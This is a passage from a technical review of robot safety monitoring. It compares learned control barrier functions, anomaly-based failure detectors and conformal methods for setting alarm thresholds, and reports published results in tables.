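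The effect of fitting worse brakes, with a = 1, depends on how the engineers use the boundary. Qadri and colleagues consider training a new controller for the new machine, with the constraint that it stay out of the old tube. Training takes the weaker brakes into account, so the controller starts slowing down early enough. In their analysis, transfer to new dynamics can make a controller overly cautious or leave it with no feasible plan, but does not make it unsafe. A monitor that only raises an alarm at the old boundary would raise it too late. At 4 metres per second, the alarm would sound 4 metres from the wall, but the robot would need 8 metres to stop.

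Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. That would bring the result closer to the failure set, which doesn't depend on the robot. Engineers could then recalculate the tube for each new robot.

### Treating unusual actions as unsafe

Castañeda and colleagues also use only safe data, but they don't require known dynamics or dense coverage. Their in-distribution barrier function keeps a system close to the states in its log, on the assumption that these are safe. They train a neural network B to minimise the sum of three terms, where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

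- **Safe states:** the average of [ε₁ − B(x)]₊ over the recorded states. This is zero once B is at least ε₁ at all of them.
- **Unsafe states:** the average of [ε₂ + B(x)]₊ over stand-in unsafe states, which pushes B below −ε₂.
- **Rate of change:** the average of [ε₃ − (∇B·(f + gu) + γ(B))]₊ over the recorded states and actions, where γ(B) plays the part of αB. This is zero once every recorded action satisfies the condition with a margin of ε₃.

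The log contains no unsafe states, so Castañeda and colleagues generate stand-ins. They first train a model that estimates how likely the demonstrators were to take each action in each state. From a recorded state, they draw random actions, keep those to which this model assigns a low probability, and use a learned dynamics model to predict the state one time step after each. They treat these predicted states as unsafe. If every driver in the log steered left at a certain corner, a state just after steering right would count as unsafe.

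The system in their tests received only camera images, so they trained further networks to compress each image into a few numbers and to predict how those numbers change. In one simulation, a round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. Without the filter, the controller steered straight for the goal, and the robot spent 46.72% of the time in collision or outside the room. The filter cut this to 0.28%. In the other, a controller drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angled turns. The car spent 81.00% of the time touching a wall without the filter and 1.56% with it.

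A simpler filter, which blocked any action the demonstrators were unlikely to take, did worse than the barrier. At its strictest setting, the collision rate was 2.48% in the room and 8.78% in the corridor, and the filter changed the controller's actions 1.7 and 2.7 times as much as the barrier did. The barrier probably did better because its rate-of-change condition accounts for where an action leads as well as how common it is.

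Training encourages the barrier to satisfy the three conditions only at a finite set of points, and Castañeda and colleagues state that they have no guarantee that any set is invariant. The method also relies on whoever supplies the data to leave out states from which failure is unavoidable. Castañeda and colleagues checked the room trajectories automatically, but collected the driving data by hand to ensure that no trajectory was heading for an unavoidable crash.

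In principle, this barrier could prevent a new kind of violation, since it needs no examples of violations. But like an anomaly detector, it can do so only if the robot has to pass through unusual states to reach the danger.

### Labelling the moments before a collision

A log of violations contains information that safe data doesn't. But builders have to decide how to label the steps just before each collision, as with the classifiers in the previous section.

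In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) leave the steps just before a collision unlabelled and infer their labels during training. In their simulations, they mark the collision state as unsafe and the nine steps before it (1.8 seconds) as unknown. They then train three networks together.

The **barrier** B has one term that pushes it above zero on safe states, one that pushes it below zero on unsafe states, and one for the rate of change:

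[−∇B·f(x, u*) − αB(x)]₊.

Here f(x, u) gives the system's motion, which Yu and colleagues assume is known for the robot, and u* is an action proposed by another network instead of the one in the log. Using u* matters when the log comes from several drivers. A control barrier function needs only one action in each state to satisfy the condition. If training requires every recorded action to satisfy it, a careless driver's actions that happened not to cause a violation will distort the barrier.

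The **actor** proposes u*. Its loss rewards actions that lead to a state with a high value of B and penalises actions that lead to an unfamiliar state.

The **rejection model** identifies unfamiliar states using two classifiers that share most of their weights but have different thresholds. It accepts a state only if both classify it as safe.

After the first tenth of training, the program starts to label the unknown steps. It simulates one step with the actor's best action, and labels the current state safe if the next state has a positive barrier value and the rejection model accepts it. Otherwise it labels the current state unsafe. Suppose a robot with a = 2 was driving at 2 metres per second when it hit a wall. When it was 1.5 metres away, full braking would have taken it to another state from which it could stop, so that step should end up labelled safe even though the trip ended in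 a crash. At 0.5 metres, no action could have prevented the crash, so that step should end up labelled unsafe.

At the start of training, one step of simulation is not enough to find this out. The program repeats the labelling as the barrier improves, so the unsafe region can gradually grow backwards from the collisions. Errors in an early barrier can spread the same way. The check for unfamiliar states is meant to prevent that, and training took noticeably longer to converge when Yu and colleagues removed it.

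They also tested the method on a physical robot, a wheeled research platform called Freight. Someone drove it among pedestrians for 40 minutes and deliberately spent about 25 of those minutes on failures. Over 30 runs, the success rates were:

| Controller | Success rate | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier critic (Yu and colleagues' method) | 93.3% | 28 |
| Standard navigation software, newer version | 86.7% | 26 |
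| Standard navigation software, older version | 80.0% | 24 |
| Controller that steers away from nearby obstacles | 80.0% | 24 |
| Plain learned barrier | 46.7% | 14 |

The advantage over the plain barrier is large, but the advantage over the newer navigation software is only two runs, which could easily be chance. The robot's top speed was only 0.22 metres per second. A machine that brakes at 2 metres per second squared could stop from that speed in about a centimetre, so the states where a collision is unavoidable form only a thin band around each obstacle.

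Both of the barrier critic's failures happened when pedestrians moved differently from those in the training data. The rejection model can keep the robot from choosing an action that leads somewhere unfamiliar, but a pedestrian can still create an unfamiliar situation. Forty minutes is also a very small sample of how people walk. Two failures are too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere, though these are the cases that matter for a monitor built from past records.

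### Lowering scores instead of changing labels

Tabbara and Sibai start with a log in which every training state is labelled safe or unsafe. Their conservative barrier function has up to six loss terms. Three serve much the same purpose as those in Castañeda and colleagues' method, except that the unsafe states come from the log. A fourth trains the barrier to violate the rate-of-change condition for recorded actions that led to an unsafe state. A fifth keeps the function smooth by penalising large changes in B between consecutive states.

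The last term makes the barrier conservative. From each safe state, the program draws random actions and uses learned dynamics to predict the states x′ that they lead to. It then adds a penalty of

τ ln Σ exp(B(x′)/τ),

averaged over the safe states, where τ is a constant. This is a smooth version of the largest barrier value among the predicted states. If τ = 1 and three actions lead to states with values of 2, 0 and −1, the penalty is about 2.17, and 84% of the downward pressure falls on the state with the value of 2. The penalty therefore mainly affects states that the barrier rates as very safe without evidence. Recorded states are largely unaffected because the other terms hold their values up.

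Tabbara and Sibai took the idea from conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that gives low value to actions missing from a fixed dataset. Unlike Castañeda and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't label unusual states unsafe. This helps when a random action from one safe state leads to another safe state, which must be common. When Tabbara and Sibai instead labelled every state reached by a random action as unsafe, a simulated swimming robot broke its speed limit more than four times as often as it did with no filter.

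They tested the filters in four simulations. In two, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. The input was the robot's exact position in one and an overhead camera image in the other. In the other two simulations, a swimming robot (Swimmer) and a one-legged robot (Hopper) had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. For these, the cost is the number of time steps spent over the limit, divided by 20. The table gives averages over several controllers.

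| Test | No filter | Plain learned barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation by position, runs with a collision | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Navigation by camera, runs with a collision | 29.0% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 34.7% |
| Swimmer, average cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.10 |
| Hopper, average cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |

The two unfiltered collision rates are averages over two controllers, while the filtered rates also include a third controller that just drives towards the goal. In the camera test, the two controllers tested both with and without filters collided in 29% of runs with no filter, 11% with the plain barrier and 0% with the conservative one. Each controller had 50 runs per filter setting, so the 0% comes from 100 runs and is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

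The filter somewhat reduced performance. With the same two controllers, the robot reached its goal in 95% of runs without a filter, 73% with the plain barrier and 90% with the conservative one. In Swimmer, the conservative barrier lowered the average reward only from 0.32 to 0.30.

The Swimmer results show that a learned filter can make a system less safe. The plain barrier raised the average number of time steps over the limit per episode from about 30 to 47. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the robot may have strayed further from the logged states in that test. With the conservative barrier, the average fell to about 12.

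These tests count an average cost below 1 as safe, so a "safe" robot can still break the limit up to 19 times in an episode. Even by this standard, one controller, trained with an offline reinforcement learning method called BCQ-L, remained unsafe with the conservative barrier. The barrier lowered its cost from 2.82 to 1.40 in Swimmer and from 3.09 to 1.16 in Hopper.

Other details of the tests probably favoured the filters. The navigating robot could change its velocity instantly, so it had no braking distance. For the camera test, Tabbara and Sibai labelled every image taken within three units of the obstacle as unsafe, so the labels already included a generous safety margin. In Swimmer and Hopper, they selected the best settings and saved version of each barrier. If they did this by running the filtered robots, a builder who has only a log could not do the same.

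The method has no formal guarantee, and Tabbara and Sibai did not test it on a physical robot or on a kind of violation that was missing from the training data. For example, the robot that had to avoid a round obstacle had learned from collisions with round obstacles. The results therefore cover only unfamiliar states that lead to a familiar kind of violation.

The in-distribution barrier's poor results should also be interpreted with some caution. It did very well in Castañeda and colleagues' own simulations, and Tabbara and Sibai found it sensitive to the threshold below which an action counts as unlikely. In the position test, the recorded trajectories were close together, so many of the manufactured unsafe states overlapped recorded safe ones.

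### Passing danger back along the log

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) compares these barriers with a new one on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a fixed obstacle. Without a filter, a controller that imitated the log completed 48.9% of episodes safely. This rose to 92.5% with a plain learned barrier, 92.9% with the in-distribution barrier, 93.6% with the conservative barrier and 98.3% with the new one. The three older barriers performed almost equally well in this test, so the large differences in Tabbara and Sibai's results may depend on the task and settings.

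The new barrier learns from the order of events in the log. It requires a function ℓ(x) that is negative once a failure has happened, such as the distance to the obstacle. For each recorded step from x to x′, training moves B(x) towards

(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), B(x′)},

with γ close to 1. The minimum means that a state can be only about as safe as what follows it. If a robot crashed after passing a point 3 metres from the wall, the negative value at the crash gradually passes back to that point, even though the distance there was still 3 metres.

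Averaging the outcomes in the log would make the result too pessimistic. Suppose two robots with a = 2 were each 5 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per second. One braked fully and stopped 1 metre short, and the other drove on and crashed, with a final value of −0.1. A barrier should give the state a value near 1, because braking would have worked. Tayal and colleagues therefore give more weight to the better outcomes. If good outcomes count nine times as much as bad ones, the estimate is 0.89, compared with 0.45 for a plain average.

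Giving more weight to better outcomes also overestimates the safety of states where luck prevented harm. For example, if a pedestrian jumped out of the way, the state before that would get too high a value. To limit such errors, Tayal and colleagues chose this weighting over taking only the best outcome.

Training uses only recorded steps, so the barrier never relies on a guess about the effect of an action that nobody took. The quadratic program still needs to predict the effects of actions while the vehicle is running, so Tayal and colleagues give it a learned model of the dynamics. Replacing this model with the true dynamics raised the share of safe episodes only from 98.3% to 99.5%. When they also used the learned model to train the barrier, the share fell to 94.6%. They say that their guarantee holds only without learning errors and that the barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

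### New obstacle positions and sizes

A robot arm has so many possible positions that dense coverage is out of reach, and it soon meets obstacles that its training data did not include. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, tested this in simulation with a seven-jointed arm that had to reach a target without touching a cylinder. A program planned the motion in small steps, and a learned barrier corrected any step that violated the condition

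B(next state) ≥ (1 − α)B(current state).

With a single fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans made with the barrier reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 versions of an ordinary collision classifier. The barrier's success rate was 83.8% with four obstacle positions. When the obstacle's position, height and radius were random, it fell to 33.0%, below the 70.5% that the ordinary classifier achieved under matching conditions.

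Ravula and Ramesh blame a shortage of data and a mismatch between training and use. They trained the barrier on the steps of a planner that ignored obstacles, and the corrected planner visited different states. The corrected planner was also often deep inside the unsafe region. Barrier functions are designed to keep a system inside its safe set, and the condition requires little progress back once the system has left. If B is −1 and α is 0.05, the next value only has to reach −0.95. After 14 steps that just meet the condition, B would still be about −0.49.

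Choosing α involves a trade-off even with the fixed obstacle. With α = 0, B is not allowed to fall, so the filter corrected 90.8% of steps and left the arm almost unable to move. With α = 1, nearly every plan reached its target, but over 40% hit the obstacle. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 gave the best results. Ravula and Ramesh propose generating new training data with the barrier switched on, which is impossible with only a fixed log.

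## Detecting failures by departure from normal operation

An anomaly detector trained only on the fleet's uneventful trips could catch the first time a wheel drops into a tram rail, as long as it scores the event as unusual. That score depends on how the engineers measure "unusual", and the common measures can give different results for the same reading.

### Measuring how unusual a reading is

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a reading is from the average of the normal ones, and takes into account how the features vary together. If x is a list of features, μ is their average in normal operation and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance is

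D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose the fleet's robots draw more motor current when their wheels turn faster, with a correlation of 0.9. If wheel speed and current are both one standard deviation above average, the distance is 1.0. If speed is one standard deviation above average and current is one below, the distance is 4.5. Each reading is ordinary by itself, but the combination is rare in normal driving and might mean that a wheel is spinning in the air.

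Distance from the average of normal behaviour works badly as a measure when normal behaviour takes several separate forms. If half the robots pass a bollard on the left and half on the right, their average position is at the bollard, and a robot about to hit it gets a distance of zero.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** avoids that problem by comparing a reading with individual records. The score is the distance to the closest normal record, or the average distance to the k closest. A robot heading for the bollard gets a high score because no robot was there in the normal records. But the monitor has to store and search many records. With k = 1, a single unnoticed violation in the log also makes similar violations look normal.

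**A learned density** is an estimate of the probability p(x) of each reading in normal operation, and −ln p(x) can serve as the score. Some recent versions use a flow, a neural network that learns a smooth path between the data and random noise with a bell-curve distribution. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces an observation back to its noise vector Z and uses the squared length ‖Z‖² as the score. If Z has 100 components, a normal observation should score about 100, and a score of 200 would be extremely unusual. This avoids calculating p(x), which is hard to do accurately with many features. However, flows often give anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones, according to *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026).

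**Random network distillation** uses two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. Engineers train the predictor network f to reproduce those outputs on normal data, and the score is

s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖.

The predictor is trained to match the target network only on normal data, so its errors tend to be larger on other data. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give the predictor six layers and the target four, which helps the predictor match the target closely on familiar inputs. The two networks may still agree on unfamiliar inputs, so a low error doesn't prove that a situation is normal.

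### Training on successes alone

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. They trained it on successful demonstrations and set its threshold from successful runs, so it used no failures. They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and on two physical tasks, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions in the simulations, they moved the camera up 10 centimetres during the run. They also changed the conditions for the physical robot by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it, or by supplying a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones.

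They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes passed, which is 50% for a useless monitor. The best score in each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These figures somewhat overstate what a builder can expect, because a builder has to choose a score before knowing which will do best. The flow-based score was the most consistent, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 physical ones.

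Reaching a balanced accuracy of 76% without any failure data is an achievement, but a monitor that passed only 76% of the fleet's safe trips would raise about 240,000 false alarms per million trips.

Unfamiliar conditions caused more false alarms. On the physical robot, thresholds set in familiar conditions sometimes flagged most runs in unfamiliar ones, including successes. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Setting a separate threshold for each new condition helped, but this requires successful runs from that condition.

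Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* by scoring short movements instead of single images. Their model learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change over the next four steps, given the recent images and the robot's commands. The score measures how poorly the observed change fits what the model learned. This can reveal a failure in which every image looks normal, such as a gripper that moves differently from its commands.

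Tests of the monitor covered four surgical tasks and 20 kinds of failure, including dropped rings, slipping needles and frozen cameras. With the wrist camera, the main version detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. The averages over four training runs were 93.4% and 4.7%. In replays, the alarm came on average about a second after the failure began, which may be too late to prevent some injuries.

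None of the 20 kinds of failure appeared in the training data, so this is direct evidence that a monitor can catch new ones. But the researchers induced 230 of the 320 failures themselves, some by conspicuous means such as drawing drops of blood over the image. They also calibrated each task's thresholds on successful runs of that task, so the low false alarm rate may not carry over to a new operating room.

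### Training on failures as well

These methods are harder to apply to a robot that attempts many different tasks. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the lid on the pot". People may give them instructions that were not in the training data, and a monitor that treats every new task as a failure would be useless. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the monitor in *SAFE* on both successful and failed runs, hoping that failures look similar across tasks.

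At each time step, the monitor takes a list of numbers e_t from the last layer of the robot's controller. A small network turns this list into a value between 0 and 1, and the danger score is the sum of the values so far. Training pushes the score up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones. The log needs only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. Another version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps.

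They set the threshold from successful runs of the training tasks and tested the monitor on tasks left out of training. In simulation, they withheld three of the ten tasks in one benchmark and one of the four tasks for each robot in another. On a physical arm, they withheld three of 13 tasks, and each task had 30 successful and 30 failed runs. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, held-out tasks | Physical robot, seen tasks | Physical robot, held-out tasks |
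|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Learned density | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| Random network distillation | 74.6 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 45.8 |

Every score in this table used failures, so the table does not compare training with and without them. For example, the Mahalanobis score was the distance from past successes minus the distance from past failures. The table shows that a trained network transferred to new tasks better than distance scores did when both had the same data.

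Even that advantage is uncertain in simulation. Most of the drop in the Mahalanobis score comes from the benchmark with one held-out task per robot, where the score fell from 88.4 to 52.8, with a standard deviation of 32 points between splits. On the other benchmark's held-out tasks, SAFE's simple network averaged 75.7 and the Mahalanobis score averaged 72.3.

Gu and colleagues attribute the transfer to a "failure zone" in the controller's features. When they mapped one controller's features in two dimensions, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. In one run, the features entered the region when the robot dropped a pot. In most of this controller's failures, its actions became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions outside the camera's view. A second controller tended to freeze instead, and its failures formed many small clusters, but SAFE still had an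 AUC of 73.5 on its held-out tasks.

On the physical robot, the map showed no clear separation between successes and failures. Gu and colleagues suspect that the tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common, which would explain the fall from 86.8 to 64.2. If so, failure data helps on a new task mainly when the robot fails in a familiar way. The test withheld tasks but not kinds of failure, and a missed grasp on a new task is probably similar to missed grasps in the training data. Even the 78.0 therefore doesn't show how well SAFE would detect a kind of failure absent from its training data.

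The label also records whether the robot finished its task in time, not whether it committed a violation. An unfinished run counts as a failure whether the robot broke a glass or merely hesitated, and a run in which it hit someone's hand but still finished in time counts as a success. Some failures in the simulations were only timeouts, which human reviewers did not recognise as failures until the last moment.

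Time limits can make a monitor look better than it is. In one of the simulated benchmarks, successful runs stop early and failed runs continue to the limit, so elapsed time alone would perfectly separate the two. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing scores at the same time step within each task. Römer and colleagues found the same problem with an earlier method that adds up its scores over a whole run, so they added up only the most recent scores.

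### The cost of stopping for harmless surprises

A monitor that treats anything unfamiliar as unsafe will sometimes stop a system that was working well. Dario and colleagues measured this effect on 2,212 synthetic images of runways. The neural network locating the runway was wrong on 20.2% of them by a strict standard. They compared three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned range for landing. The second rejected images whose brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The third rejected a result if the network's internal features fell outside the ranges seen in correct detections. All figures below are percentages of all images.

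| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The monitor based on image statistics was barely better than chance. It rejected 20% of the images that the network got wrong and 19% of those it got right. The monitor based on internal features was more informative, rejecting 20% of the errors and 8% of the correct results. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 39% of the correct results.

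Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness, and the monitor based on image statistics caught many more errors. But it rejected every image in five of the 15 settings. With medium defocus blur, for example, it discarded all the images, including the 58% in which the network still found the runway. With a medium blur like frosted glass, it missed 85% of the errors, presumably because that blur hardly changed the four statistics.

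The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare corruptions, but conclude that monitors like these reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. Their image monitor was deliberately simple, and one with learned features might do better. But even a much better one would reject some images the network could handle, and losing visual guidance just before touchdown may itself be dangerous.

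### Filtering out harmless anomalies

Rolland and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by adding a second stage to judge whether an anomaly matters. The first stage divides each camera image into patches and uses at most a few dozen successful demonstrations to store the average and standard deviation of the patches' features at each moment. It then finds the moment that best matches the current image, so working slowly does not count as unusual. The distance between them is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features, so it would give the same score to both combinations of wheel speed and current in the earlier example.

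If enough patches look unusual, a vision-language model receives the current image, the matching image from a demonstration, a map of the unusual patches and a description of the task. The model then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure. For example, it should ignore someone walking in the background but not a spilled cup.

In tests on a soldering robot, the first stage had an AUC of 86.7%, compared with 82.6% for the flow-based score from FAIL-Detect. But the first stage had learned to detect anomalies of any sort, so when the researchers counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images it passed fell by 23 percentage points. With the filter, the system flagged 85.8% of failure images and passed 74.8% of the others, though the filter also dismissed a few real failures.

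A filter like this can only cancel alarms, so it can't improve recall. It relies on the model's general knowledge, which probably covers spilled coffee better than a fault peculiar to one machine. If the filter cancels the alarm for a new kind of failure because it fails to identify the danger, the system loses the main advantage of anomaly detection.

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, uses the controller's own uncertainty. It has the controller propose many action sequences for the same moment and measures their entropy. Entropy works better than variance here because a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side may propose two very different but equally sensible paths, which would have high variance. FIPER raises an alarm only when the images are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain.

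Across three simulated and two physical tasks, this rule caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successes. An alarm on either signal alone would have caught every failure but left only 5% of successes without an alarm. The combined rule will miss failures in which the controller is confidently wrong. For example, a delivery robot that drives steadily towards a glass door might set off neither signal.

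### Predicting the result of an action

A monitor that examines just the present may detect a mistake only after the robot has made it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) combines a detector for current failures with a prediction of what the robot's next actions will do. The detector compresses the camera images into 256 numbers and converts these into a risk score. It learned from successful and failed runs. The target score was zero throughout each success and rose steadily from zero to one during each failure, because the early part of a failed run often looks normal.

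They then froze the detector and trained a predictor, which takes the current 256 numbers and the robot's proposed actions, usually the next ten, and estimates what the numbers will be after those actions. The detector's scoring layer rates this predicted state, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. The predictor does use the actions, since its score on the main measure below fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task.

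This measure averages two numbers, the share of successful runs without an alarm and the mean credit for failed runs. Earlier alarms earn more credit, from 1 for an alarm at the start to 0.5 for one halfway through and 0 for a miss. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always raises an alarm immediately.

In simulation, Liu and colleagues trained each monitor on 192 or 300 runs and used separate runs to choose settings, set thresholds and test. ReAP scored highest with all four robot controllers. With OpenVLA, which Gu and colleagues had also used, ReAP scored 0.701, compared with 0.622 for SAFE's simple network and 0.584 for random network distillation trained only on successes.

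Much of ReAP's lead came from earlier alarms. On the same test, FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy (80.8%) than ReAP (77.0%). SAFE's simple network reached 79.7% with its original labels, although Liu and colleagues trained it with their own rising labels for the main comparison. But if a missed failure counts as an alarm at the very end, ReAP's alarms came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 81% for FIPER and 93% for SAFE. ReAP might therefore suit an operator who can still intervene, though FIPER might be better for someone who only wants to sort recordings afterwards.

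The researchers also trained a separate monitor for each of three tasks on a physical two-armed robot, and tested each one on 40 runs.

| Task | Training runs | ReAP | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 200 | 0.603 | 0.624 (SAFE) |
| Stacking plates | 42 | 0.818 | 0.801 (SAFE) |
| Picking up cubes | 40 | 0.718 | 0.668 (FIPER) |

One extra false alarm lowers the score by about 0.02, so the differences for cloth and plates are negligible. ReAP ran while the robot worked, but its alarms did not stop the robot. The tests therefore measured when ReAP would have raised an alarm, but not whether stopping the robot at that moment would have prevented the failure. The predictor added only 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the controller needed to choose its actions.

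ReAP transferred fairly well between controllers on the same tasks. A monitor trained on OpenVLA's runs scored 0.746 on another controller, compared with 0.780 for one trained on that controller's own runs.

ReAP's advantage transferred much less well to new tasks. When Liu and colleagues withheld three of the ten OpenVLA tasks from training, ReAP scored 0.568 on them, SAFE's recurrent network 0.556, and random network distillation, which was trained only on successes, 0.552. ReAP's lead over random network distillation was 0.117 when the training data included all the tasks but only 0.016 on the withheld ones, well within the variation between training runs. All three monitors also had help from thresholds set on successful runs of the withheld tasks. In this experiment, recorded failures therefore clearly helped on familiar tasks but gave almost no measurable advantage on new ones.

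## Setting the alarm threshold and what can be guaranteed

Engineers turn a danger score into an alarm by choosing a threshold. If they keep some recorded violations out of training, they can use those violations to choose a threshold that limits the chance of missing the next violation. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from held-back examples, and it works with any score, however crude.

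### A threshold from held-back violations

Suppose engineers hold back n violations, score them with the finished monitor, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. The monitor raises an alarm for any score at or above the threshold, so it misses a new violation only if that violation scores lower. The new violation would then be among the k lowest of all n + 1. If it is equally likely to take any place in the order, then

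P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1).

If the fleet's engineers train on 101 of their 200 violations and hold back 99, the fifth lowest score among those 99 gives a bound of 5/100, or 5%. They can't reuse the training violations to set the threshold, because training raises the scores of those violations and the threshold would be too high for new ones.

With 19 held-back violations, setting the alarm threshold at their lowest score bounds the chance of missing a new violation at 1/20, or 5%. With fewer than 19, the only way to guarantee 5% is to flag almost everything. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to robots and found that about 30 unsafe examples were enough for a 5% bound without too many false alarms.

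They tested it on a driver warning system that predicted where other road users would go. A situation counted as unsafe if another road user came too close, so most of the "violations" were not crashes. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes, a set of 952 recorded driving scenes, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false positive rate was well below 1%. They also tested it on a robot gripper, using a neural network's estimate of whether each grasp would succeed. With a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 4% of successful ones.

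Luo and colleagues then replaced the gripper's score with random numbers. The miss rate still met the bound, but the monitor flagged 90% to 95% of successful grasps. A bad score therefore produces more false alarms but doesn't break the guarantee. In each of these tests, the new cases and the held-back ones came from a random split of the same dataset, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show what would happen in another city.

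### What the 5% averages over

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 violations that the engineers might have held back, so the threshold from their particular set may do better or worse. The chance that its true miss rate exceeds 5% is about 44%, and the chance that it exceeds 10% is about 2.5%. With 19 held-back violations, the chance of exceeding 10% is about 14%.

Engineers who want more confidence in their own threshold can set it lower. Setting it at the second lowest of 99 scores gives a miss rate of at most 5% with 96% confidence. For 95% confidence, 59 violations are enough if the threshold is set at the lowest score, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Luo and colleagues argue that this stronger guarantee takes far more data, but their formula, which gives about 600 violations for the same miss rate and confidence, is loose when misses are rare.

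Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to a driver who will face one collision at most, but a company with a large fleet could have many misses at once. They found little sign of clustering in their driving data, but they took only one trajectory from each scene, which would remove much of the clustering a real fleet would experience.

The bound also averages over kinds of violation, so a monitor can meet it while missing every violation of any one kind that makes up less than 5% of the total. Suppose wheels dropping into tram rails make up 4% of future violations and the monitor misses them all. If it misses 1% of the others, its overall miss rate is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01, or just under 5%.

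The monitor can't miss all new kinds of violation, though, if together they are common enough. The Good–Turing estimate for the fleet was that 15% of future recorded violations will be of kinds missing from the log. A monitor that misses at most 5% of all violations can miss at most a third of those. The held-back violations make this bound possible because some are of kinds absent from the 101 used for training, so their scores show how the monitor responds to unfamiliar kinds.

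The guard model that Feng and colleagues tested caught well under half of the violations of withheld kinds. Catching two thirds of them would require a lower threshold, which would again mean more false alarms on safe conversations.

### Calibrating on successes

Robotics researchers often have many successful runs but few failures, so they calibrate on the successes. By the same argument, this limits false alarms instead of misses. Römer and colleagues describe a simple version that takes the highest score from each held-out successful run and sets one constant threshold above most of these scores.

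A constant threshold works poorly if the score normally rises and falls during a task. Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* therefore use functional conformal prediction, which lets the threshold change over time. A common version splits the held-back successes into two groups. One group supplies the average score μ_t at each moment t. For each run in the other group, the method finds the largest amount by which the score exceeded that average, and it chooses a band width h_t that a share 1 − α of these runs stayed within. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes

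μ_t + h_t.

A new successful run then has at most an α probability of setting off an alarm at any point during the run. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. With α = 5%, random scores would meet the guarantee while missing about 95% of failures.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier robot failure detectors with calibrated alarms, including SAFE. All four guarantee only the false alarm rate. The paper's own monitor also uses held-back failures. It keeps only thresholds for which the data show, with 90% confidence, that the false alarm rate is low enough and that the monitor catches enough failures before or as they happen. If no threshold passes, it reports that it can't meet the targets.

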